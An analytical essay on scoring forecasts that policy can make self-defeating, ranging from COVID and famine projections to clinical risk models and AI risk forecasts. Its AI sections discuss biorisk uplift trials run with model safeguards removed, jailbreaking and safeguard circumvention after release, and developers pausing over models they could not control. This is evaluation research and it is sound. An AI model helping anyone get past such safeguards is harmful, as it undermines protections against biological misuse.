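The same argument broke out on a much larger scale in 2020. On 16 March, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team released *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9. It predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States from an unmitigated epidemic, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. Mitigation, in which the sick isolate, their households quarantine and older people keep their distance, might halve the deaths, which would still leave about 250,000 in Great Britain. The report therefore favoured suppression, a stricter set of measures that would make the epidemic shrink. Britain went into lockdown a week later.

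The report forecast 510,000 deaths assuming no control measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour, a combination it called unlikely. The fact that 510,000 people didn't die is no evidence against this forecast, though it is usually what people mean when they say the report failed. The no-action forecast could still have been wrong, and some of its parts can be checked.

It starts from an estimate that each infected person would infect 2.4 others in a population with no immunity. In a textbook model where everybody mixes at random, the share z of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

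z = 1 − e^(−2.4z),

which gives 88%. The Imperial model, which places people in households, schools and workplaces, gave 81%, according to CEBM's *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), a review from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine. That is about 53 million people in Great Britain, so 510,000 deaths implies that about 1% of infected people would die.

Researchers can check the 1% fatality rate wherever the virus has spread by comparing deaths with the number of people who have antibodies, and a lockdown doesn't much affect the result. They can't check the 81% infection rate the same way, because it assumes that people carry on as usual while thousands die every day. If frightened people saw less of each other and each infected person infected only 1.5 others, the textbook formula would give 58% infected instead of 88%, and deaths would fall by a third without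 any government order. So 510,000 is a reasonable estimate of deaths if nobody reacts at all, but it is probably too high for what would happen if the government did nothing.

The same ambiguity affects the researchers' later claims of success. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Seth Flaxman says measures such as lockdowns saved about 3.1 million lives in 11 countries. The estimate compares recorded deaths with a model in which the virus keeps spreading at its initial rate, so it attributes to government measures any lives saved by caution people would have shown anyway.

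The forecast for what did happen, a lockdown, was easier to test. On 25 March, two days after the lockdown began, Ferguson told Members of Parliament that British deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000 and could be much lower. Some commentators took this as an admission that the forecast of 510,000 deaths without action had been wrong. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, found that the news report cited for one such claim didn't seem to support it. The new forecast was for a different case, with restrictions in force and more hospital capacity. But the UK passed 20,000 recorded deaths before the end of April, with the restrictions still in place. Critics paid less attention to this forecast, which was plainly too low, than to the 510,000 figure, which couldn't be scored because the government did act.

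### Forecasts too short for policy to matter

Epidemic forecasters can avoid most of these disputes by forecasting only a short time ahead. People who die of Covid-19 usually caught it weeks earlier, so neither a lockdown ordered today nor a forecast published today can change next week's deaths much. Boeken and colleagues quote Johannes Bracher and colleagues, who in 2021 chose horizons at which the outcomes should be "largely unaffected by yet unknown changes in public health interventions". The response function is then nearly flat, so an accurate forecast exists and ordinary scoring rewards honesty. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began in April 2020, collected forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

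Short-range accuracy is weak evidence about a distant risk, though. Using data to the end of August, the Ebola model came close at short range, overestimating Liberia's cases eleven days later by 9% and underestimating Sierra Leone's sixteen days later by 7%. But four months after the data ended, its no-action figure for Liberia was 28 times the recorded count.

Compounding growth explains part of the difference. Suppose one forecaster thinks cases double every 20 days and another thinks every 25. After two weeks their forecasts differ by only 10%, which is easy to mistake for noise in the reports. After 145 days, the period from the last Sierra Leone data to 20 January, the first forecast is 2.7 times the second. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a model can predict well in the short term while resting on wrong assumptions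 about how the disease spreads.

A short horizon also limits a forecast's use. If policy can't change the outcome in time, the forecast can help a hospital find beds for people already infected, but it can't help a government decide which infections to prevent.

### Choosing the scenario that came closest

Another American project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, made projections three to twelve months ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed its 14 public rounds of projections from February 2021 to November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams modelled the same four scenarios. The scenarios usually combined two uncertainties, each with two values, such as vaccine coverage of 70% or 80% and slow or fast spread of a new variant.

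As with the climate projections, a projection could miss because either the scenario or the model was wrong. To separate these errors, Howerton and colleagues first compared the scenarios' assumptions with what happened. They discarded every week after an unforeseen variant became dominant, which removed 20% of the weeks. For each remaining week, they kept the one or sometimes two scenarios closest to the actual vaccine coverage and variant. This left 31% of all scenario-week combinations, and they judged the models mainly on those.

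Howerton and colleagues chose the scenarios based on each scenario's assumptions, without looking at which projection had turned out best. Picking the best projection afterwards would have made almost any set of four look good. They acknowledge that their method still gives scenario modellers an advantage over ordinary forecasters, who don't get four attempts.

Unforeseen variants made the scenarios out of date in half of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. In the weeks unaffected by these variants, the combined projection of all the teams was much better than a single team's, but still overconfident. Its 95% ranges contained the actual number of cases 79% of the time, compared with 40% for the typical single model. It was much more accurate than assuming cases would stay at their current level, but less accurate than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which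 had newer data. It also identified only 24% of the periods when the disease was increasing, which health services most need to know about.

The separation of assumption errors from model errors seems to have been imperfect. If the models were sound, the scenario closest to reality should usually have produced the best projections, but it did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In some of the others, the two kinds of error may have cancelled out, as they did in some climate projections of the 1970s.

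The lack of data on what people did matters more for self-defeating forecasts. Three rounds included scenarios about distancing, masks and similar measures, and Howerton and colleagues couldn't assess any of them without that data. Vaccination was easier to assess because health services count doses. Asking people what they did is a poor substitute for such records. Memon and colleagues cite a national study in Kenya in which 12% of people reported not wearing masks, but observers found that nearly 90% wore them improperly or not at all.

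The method also doesn't score projections for the option not taken. One round compared a future where regulators authorised vaccines for children with one where they didn't. Regulators authorised the vaccines, so case counts couldn't test the second projection, even though the aim was to estimate the difference between the two. Howerton and colleagues say they didn't try to assess such differences, but suggest that modellers could rerun old projections with corrected assumptions, as Hausfather and colleagues proposed for climate models.

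Modellers still distinguish between the two kinds of projection. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, written for American health departments, separates forecasts of what will happen from scenarios. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software that makes it easier to run such comparisons for other diseases.

### Hunger maps that already include the aid

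Famine forecasters, by contrast, start with a forecast that accounts for the response. Governments, United Nations agencies and charities use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) to classify hunger in five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. An area is in famine if at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger kills at least two in every 10,000 people each day.

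The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in the 1980s, publishes maps of each area's current food insecurity phase and the phase expected some months later. The projection is close to an unconditional forecast, because analysts include the food aid they think will arrive. An exclamation mark on the map means the area would probably be at least one phase worse without aid. For example, a district in phase 3 (crisis) with an exclamation mark would probably be in phase 4 (emergency) or worse without it.

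The mark is a simple way to publish forecasts for both action and no action. It guards against part of the preparedness paradox, since a donor who sees a district in phase 3 is less likely to conclude that it can manage alone. But it is much coarser than the hydrologist's pair of probabilities. It doesn't give the chance of famine without aid, or show whether a district would be one phase worse or two.

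Researchers usually test FEWS NET's accuracy by comparing the projected phase with the phase its analysts later assign for the same period. This leaves room for bias, because the same organisation makes the forecast and judges the outcome. The test is also easy to pass where conditions change slowly. If 85% of districts stay in the same phase from one season to the next, always predicting no change will be right 85% of the time.

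Aid makes the comparison harder still. Suppose analysts project phase 4 for 100 districts, assuming the aid already planned. The projection alarms donors, who send extra food to 60 of the districts, and 45 of those end up in phase 3. Of the 40 that receive only the planned aid, 30 reach phase 4. The projection was right for only 45 of the 100 districts, but for 75% of those where aid matched the analysts' assumption. Even that figure may be too low, because donors probably sent the extra food to the districts in most danger, so the other 40 were milder cases.

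Forecasters warned of a crisis in Somalia from late 2010, but large-scale aid came late, and the famine of 2011 killed roughly a quarter of a million people. In September 2022, analysts projected a famine in two Somali districts, Baidoa and Burhakaba, before the end of the year. Aid increased, the rains were slightly better than feared, and the districts didn't cross the famine thresholds. A yes-or-no score would count the projection as a false alarm, yet researchers later estimated that the drought had caused tens of thousands of extra deaths across the country that year. A score based on the death rate would have shown how close the projection came, although it still couldn't separate the effect of the aid from that of the rain.

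An exclamation mark on a FEWS NET map means that an area's food insecurity would probably be at least one phase worse without aid. Testing this would require districts that lost aid for reasons unrelated to how hungry they were. The American aid cuts of early 2025 came close to providing such districts, because the US government made them for political reasons. But the cuts also took FEWS NET offline for months, which interrupted the record that researchers would need for the comparison.

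### Scoring a risk model as if nobody had been treated

Doctors routinely use models that estimate a patient's risk, such as the chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, and prescribe a preventive drug if the risk is high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues noted that such a model looks less accurate once the drug starts working. A hospital would want to know how accurate the model's predictions would have been if nobody had taken the drug.

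Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk without treatment for each of 1,000 patients. Half have diabetes, which the model does not include, and their true untreated risk is 30%. The others' true untreated risk is 10%, so the model is right on average. A drug halves the risk, and doctors give it to 80% of the patients with diabetes and 20% of the rest.

| | With diabetes | Without diabetes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
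| Treated patients | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Their heart attacks | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Untreated patients | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Their heart attacks | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Weight for each untreated patient | 5 | 1.25 | |
| Weighted heart attacks | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Of the 1,000 patients, 135 had a heart attack, so the model seems to exaggerate the risk by half. Excluding the treated patients hardly helps, because doctors had left mainly low-risk patients untreated. Of the 500 who took no drug, 70 (14%) had a heart attack.

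The remedy is to weight each untreated patient so that they also represent similar patients who took the drug. One in five patients with diabetes went untreated, so each untreated one counts five times. Four in five patients without diabetes went untreated, so each untreated one counts 1.25 times. The weighted total is 200 heart attacks in 1,000 patients, or 20%, which matches the model's prediction. Chen and colleagues applied the same inverse weighting to decision markets, where a lottery rather than doctors' ordinary choices determined the action.

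The weights can also change which model scores better. A rival model that gave every patient a 13.5% risk would have a slightly better Brier score than the original model on the raw records, 0.117 against 0.121 (lower is better). With the weights, the rival would score 0.164 and the original 0.160. In effect, the rival did better on the raw records because the drug had lowered patients' risk, just as the sceptic who wrote down a low flood risk after the council had started work on the levee benefited from the levee.

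Real patients also start treatment partway through the ten years. To handle this, Ruth Keogh and Nan van Geloven follow each patient until treatment begins and then drop that patient from the calculation. Patients who start early are often getting worse, so those who remain untreated are unusually healthy. To correct for this, they recalculate the weights as time passes, using each patient's records up to that point.

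The method fails if doctors act on information they don't record. If the hospital in the example had no record of who had diabetes, it would know only that half of all patients went untreated. It would count each untreated patient twice, get 14% again, and wrongly conclude that the model exaggerates, and it couldn't detect the mistake from its data.

It also fails if doctors treat every patient of a certain kind, because no untreated patients are left to represent them. It becomes unreliable well before that. If doctors treated 99% of the 500 patients with diabetes, only five would go untreated. Each of the five would count a hundred times, so one extra heart attack among them would raise the estimated risk for all 500 by 20 percentage points.

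A randomised trial avoids the problem of doctors' unrecorded reasons for treating a patient, because chance decides who gets the drug. Researchers can then measure the risk without treatment directly in the untreated group. But doctors can't ethically withhold a drug they already know to be effective, so trials tend to supply this evidence only while a treatment is new.

The calculation also assumes that treating one patient doesn't change another's risk. That is reasonable for heart attacks but false for Ebola, where isolating one patient protects the neighbours. An untreated patient in a town full of treatment units therefore doesn't show what would happen without the units. Whole outbreaks or districts could be the cases instead, but there are far fewer of them. Donors rarely choose to leave the hungriest districts without food aid, and when they do, the reason is often a war that makes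 the hunger worse, so weighting would rely on a few unusual districts, much like the five patients with diabetes.

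## Which parts of AI risk forecasts have been scored

Doctors can learn from thousands of patients and famine forecasters from hundreds of districts, but AI risk forecasters have no set of catastrophes to compare. However, a forecast of an AI catastrophe usually combines several smaller claims, some of which people can already measure.

A forecast that somebody will use AI to cause an epidemic depends on when AI models gain the relevant ability, how much they help a person who wants to do harm, what safeguards are in place, and how much harm follows.

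| Link | Question | What action can do | What can score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | When does a model reach a stated ability? | A pause can delay it and investment can hasten it | Tests of each new model |
| Help | How much does the model raise a person's chance of completing a harmful task? | Nothing, for a model that already exists | Trials with the safeguards removed |
| Safeguards | What stops people from using that help? | This link consists of action | Tests of the safeguards, and records of what companies and governments did |
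| Harm | How many people die? | Action on any earlier link can prevent it | Epidemics, which are rare |

The help link is like the river's height in the hydrologist's bulletins, because publishing an estimate of how much a particular model helps doesn't change how much it helps. Developers may respond by training their next model without the dangerous knowledge, so the estimate has to specify which model it covers. The safeguards link is more like her 90% chance that the council would raise the levee, because both are forecasts of what people will do.

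### An ability that arrived five years early

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives numerical estimates for most of these links. The researchers surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Each person estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

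The researchers then asked how the risk would change if AI turned out to have each of 13 abilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert's estimate of the risk rose to 1.5% under that assumption.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% without two safeguards and 0.4% with them. AI companies would have to prevent "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse), and the law would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The 1.25% figure is a no-action forecast, and the 0.4% figure is its partner. Taking the medians at face value, the experts expected the safeguards to remove (1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3), or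 about 89%, of the risk that AI had added. A forecaster who accepted both medians and thought there was a 70% chance of both safeguards would have an unconditional forecast of about 0.66% for this scenario.

Only the arrival link, the forecast of when AI would match the virologists, has been scored, and the forecasters did badly. The median respondent expected this only after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that the experts' answers about this ability prompted the researchers to check whether models already had it, and that OpenAI's o3 model had reached the threshold by April 2025. The median forecast was therefore at least five years too late. It had no chance to defeat itself, because the study came out after the model did.

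If the experts had kept to their own answers, they should then have raised their risk estimate for 2028 from 0.3% towards 1.5%. A later survey of 77 forecasters, described below, still had a median of 0.3%, for a slightly broader event. The two groups weren't the same people, so this doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. But it suggests that forecasters who had seen models pass the test didn't think this raised the risk fivefold. They may have expected safeguards to work, or doubted that a model that answers virology questions well would be much help to someone with no lab experience.

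The outcome in 2028 will hardly help settle this. If there is no epidemic, a 0.3% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.000009 and a 1.5% forecast will have a score of 0.000225.

### A laboratory trial of the help link

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

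Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus used in gene therapy. These tasks imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

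Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a laboratory study. The study's participants never saw the predictions, so the predictions couldn't affect the results and can be scored in the ordinary way.

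| Median forecast | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The 12% was a reasonable forecast. If the true rate had been 12%, the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people would have been about 9%. The 27% was much worse. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would have been only about 0.4%.

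The forecasts of AI's relative effect were better than the forecasts of success rates. The trial had so few successes that its results are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6, and all three ratios that the forecasters implied are inside that range. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied success on the three core tasks by about 1.3. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but they implied almost exactly that ratio. This may be a coincidence, since the sample of virologists was small and the researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial. Even so, it shows that a forecaster can be badly wrong about how hard a task is for beginners and still be roughly right about how much AI helps.

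There were other signs of modest help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work after the preliminary exercise into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the others got that far.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers planned it assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but at the rates they observed, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore much stronger evidence against the forecast of 27% than against the idea that AI helps.

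### How much the result changed the risk forecasts

Parry and colleagues had also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

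That change is small given that the result surprised most of the forecasters, but the trial measured only one step on the path to harm. A forecaster who thinks the danger comes mainly from trained biologists or a state weapons programme has little reason to change their forecast because of how undergraduates performed. Others may have already assumed that safeguards would keep malicious users from getting the models' help.

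The forecasters did treat AI's help to participants as relevant to the risk. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the others succeeded, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. If a later trial finds a large effect, someone can check whether the same forecasters raise their estimates as they said they would, and if not, why.

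Predicting the trial accurately also didn't prove that a forecaster was right about epidemics. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial best gave a median risk of 0.18% beforehand and 0.10% afterwards. Parry and colleagues describe the differences between groups with different accuracy as small, and nobody can tell whether 0.10% is more accurate than 0.2%. An accurate forecast of one link is a reason to trust the forecaster on that link, but a weaker reason to trust them on links that need other knowledge, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic.

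### Tests with safeguards off and on

The trial could score the help link because the researchers had removed some of the safeguards. Suppose a model would raise a beginner's chance of success from 5% to 25%, but its safeguards block nearly every dangerous question. Almost nobody outside the laboratory would succeed, just as if the model had been useless, so an onlooker might call the safeguards unnecessary. That would be the preparedness paradox, and a trial with the safeguards off would expose it by measuring how much the model can help.

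A trial with three groups could measure the safeguards too. Here are some invented results.

| Group | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 5% |
| Model with its safeguards on | 8% |
| The same model with its safeguards off | 25% |

The model adds 20 points without safeguards, and the safeguards remove 17 of them, or 85%. The experts' figures of 1.25% and 0.4% imply a comparable 89%, but part of that came from screening DNA orders, which a trial of this kind leaves out.

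Researchers can run the same model both ways at once, which the hydrologist can't do because her town either has the higher levee or it doesn't. They can also assign people to each version at random, which makes this better evidence than the comparison of countries after the year 2000.

Studies have usually tested models with either their normal safeguards or weaker ones, but not both. In 2024 OpenAI gave participants research versions of a model with weaker safeguards, while RAND used public models that refused some requests. Neither study found a clear effect. OpenAI's result suggests that the model was not much help, but RAND's could also mean that the safeguards were working.

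In a 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those who could use AI earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those who had only the internet, though the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. The difference between the scores measures how much AI helped with the planning. Adding a group that used the model as the public receives it would show how much of that help the safeguards prevent.

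The figure with safeguards on can go out of date faster than the figure with them off. What a model can do without safeguards changes fairly slowly, as users learn to ask better questions and build tools around it. The figure with safeguards on reflects a few testers' attempts to get past one version of them. After release, far more people look for ways around the safeguards, and anyone who finds one can publish it, so the 8% could rise close to 25% within a day. If a developer publishes the model itself for anyone to download, users can remove the safeguards, and only the 25% is relevant.

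Governments are also adopting safeguards. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists a report in *Science* on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Nobody has shown that the 2025 survey caused either step. But if such measures spread, a 2028 without the predicted harm won't test the experts' 1.25% forecast, which assumed no such measures. Anyone scoring the 0.4% forecast instead will first have to decide whether the new rules meet the legal requirement that the experts were told to imagine.

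### Old models and a missing repeat

A score for the help link applies only to the models tested, and those in the Active Site trial came out in or before the summer of 2025. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's senior investigators notes that companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running. He proposes repeating such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers can run on every model. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he compares with an estimated $2.9 million for one of the leading written tests in biology. He thinks the shortage of people who can run trials is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

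How quickly the result goes out of date depends on why the novices failed. A better chatbot could help a lot if the models gave them bad advice, but would make little difference if they lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. They also report that newer models give more accurate advice. Hong and colleagues had also seen that the models often produced incorrect sequences in the DNA task.

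Other evidence points to hands-on skill as the barrier. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. AI also had a much larger effect on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on computer-based biology problems, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The gap between that result and the laboratory one is roughly what you'd expect if hands-on work were a separate barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on that barrier, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

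Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help to separate these explanations, but there doesn't seem to be a repeat yet. After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters had expected much slower progress on the virology test than occurred, and had overestimated success in the laboratory, so it's unclear from their record whether these numbers are too high or too low.

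### Grading AI 2027

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research concern the arrival link. The best known is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company and then improves itself into superintelligence during 2027. The scenario included many figures that readers could check later.

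In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo compared those figures with what had happened. Overall, they estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The scenario's predictions varied a great deal in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of fixing software bugs would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Company valuations reached $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted.

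The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. The individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo published both versions, but they chose between them after the results were in.

Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute one of the low grades mainly to a change in their own estimates. The scenario included figures for how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies, and by 2026 they thought the starting figure had been too high. For example, a forecaster might believe that the speed-up is 1.3 times and will reach 1.5, then later decide that it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The speed-up grew by the predicted 0.2, but measured from the original starting estimate of 1.3, it didn't grow at all.

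By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. The rise from 65% does not show that progress sped up, because the graders dropped some of the old predictions from the new assessment, including those about mid-2025 test scores, where the scenario had been far too fast. They also admitted some clear misses, such as the prediction that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026.

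The pace of events relative to a scenario is a useful summary, but a scenario can't be given a Brier score because it describes one path and gives no probabilities. *AI 2027* also wasn't its authors' median forecast. It had AI outperforming the best human coders in March 2027, but Lifland's median for that at the time was 2030. If it happens in 2029, the scenario will have been two years too early and Lifland's median a year too late.

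Surveys that ask for numbers are easier to score. Epoch AI analysed a 2025 survey with the AI Futures Project and another group. Respondents expected the best score on the bug-fixing test to reach 88% by the end of that year, and it reached 81%. But AI companies' revenue was about twice what they expected. These results and the virology test don't show that forecasters consistently overestimate or underestimate the speed of AI progress.

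### A forecast that assumes nobody slows down

The August 2026 update also changed what the AI Futures Project's forecasts mean. The project forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The forecasters later admitted that they had never been clear about whether those dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Some had assumed that no government would, although their documentation implied the opposite. From August, all their forecasts are "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible".

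This makes them no-action forecasts, which suits forecasters who are also campaigning for action. The group published proposals for slowing the leading American companies in the same month, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. If governments follow their advice, an unconditional forecast of 2028 would be wrong, but the conditional one could still be right. However, the group gives no probability that the condition will hold and no forecast for the case where it doesn't, and a reader would need both to estimate when automated coders will actually arrive.

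It is unclear whether the condition still holds, because some developers paused training in 2026. The group's example of something the condition rules out is government intervention, but these companies paused by choice. If they paused because they couldn't control their models, one could argue that the obstacle was technical and the condition still holds. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, thinks that alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, could become the bottleneck for an automated coder. On that view, the need to fix misbehaving models is one of the limits on how fast AI can feasibly progress. One could also argue that the condition has failed, because the companies could have continued and chose not to. The update doesn't settle this, and by late November 2026 the group had published no newer timelines forecast that did.

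Suppose the condition has failed. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If one arrives by then despite the pauses, it would presumably have arrived without them too, so his forecast scores 0.16. If none arrives, he can say the pauses delayed it and ask for the forecast not to count. But a rule that counts only the hits is worthless, because a forecaster gets the best score by always saying 100%.

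A fairer rule would extend the deadline by the total length of the pauses. If every leading company had stopped for six months, the deadline would move to July 2030, and the miss would count in full if the predicted event had not happened by then. This rule is still rough because the delay could be shorter than the pause. Researchers can prepare the next training run while they wait, and a pause at one company doesn't stop its rivals.

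The better remedy is to rerun the forecasting model, as climate scientists do. The AI Futures Project's model is well suited to this because since August it has explicitly simulated the leading company's training runs, which the group says lets it predict the effect of policies that reduce computing power. Someone could save the August version, enter the computing power that companies actually used, and compare the new forecast date with the outcome. The group keeps revising its code and parameters, so rerunning a later version would test a different forecast.

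People can also test the model's inputs without waiting for 2030. In the simplest version, AI multiplies the speed of coding by u today, and the excess over 1 doubles every five months until the speed-up reaches 20 times. The wait in months is then

5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimates that u, the speed-up, is 2, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. His rough lower bound is 1.04, based on a METR study of software developers whose results METR itself thought too low. That gives 44 months, or about April 2030. In an internal survey, Anthropic staff estimated a speed-up of about 4, which gives 13 months, or September 2027. These estimates put the date more than two and a half years apart, and a randomised trial of programmers could narrow the range now. If the speed-up follows the five-month doubling, a value of 2 in August 2026 should become 3 by January 2027 and 5 by June.

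Judges will find it harder to establish whether the milestone has arrived. A company is unlikely to have to choose between firing all its engineers and giving up AI, so judges would have to guess which it would choose. They could agree on a substitute test, such as whether a company has stopped hiring human programmers while its output keeps growing. They should do so before 2030, while neither side knows which definition will favour it.

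## Whether AI risk forecasts can be judged as a whole

People can now measure parts of an AI risk forecast, such as how much AI speeds up programming. A forecast that AI will kill or disempower humanity is harder to check, and many people think nobody could ever judge it. Their argument goes like this:

1. Only a catastrophe, or its absence, could show whether the forecast was accurate.
2. If AI kills everybody, nobody will be around to score the forecast.
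3. If nothing happens, the forecaster can say that precautions prevented the catastrophe.
4. So nobody can ever judge the forecast.

The argument is equally a problem for people who think AI is safe. If someone puts the risk at one in a million and AI then kills everybody, nobody will be left to mark that forecast wrong either. So the argument is not a reason to prefer the low estimate to the high one.

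The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a version of this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in July 2024. They argue that nobody can evaluate extinction forecasts and that governments shouldn't base policy on them. Their argument doesn't rely on the premise about precautions. They call their objection empirical, so better evidence could in theory answer it, and they don't object to forecasts of AI milestones.

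They see three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. She can count similar past events, derive the probability from a trusted theory, or point to her record on other forecasts. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids. They can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable set of cases or theory.

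Their forecasts therefore differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure near zero. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

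Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander objected, in a comment on their blog when it was called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. That seems right, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main point that a government owes people more than a number to justify limiting their freedom. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they favour policies that make society more resilient, which would help under a wide range of risk estimates.

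### Catching a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record of past forecasts could help, and they support this with a thought experiment. One forecaster always reports the true probability of an event. Another does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates every risk smaller than that. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better average Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it would take about a hundred million.

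The trillion figure assumes that the two forecasters in the thought experiment answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck in which events each of them drew. If they answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, because they give identical forecasts for everything above 1%, and only the rarer events could make their scores differ.

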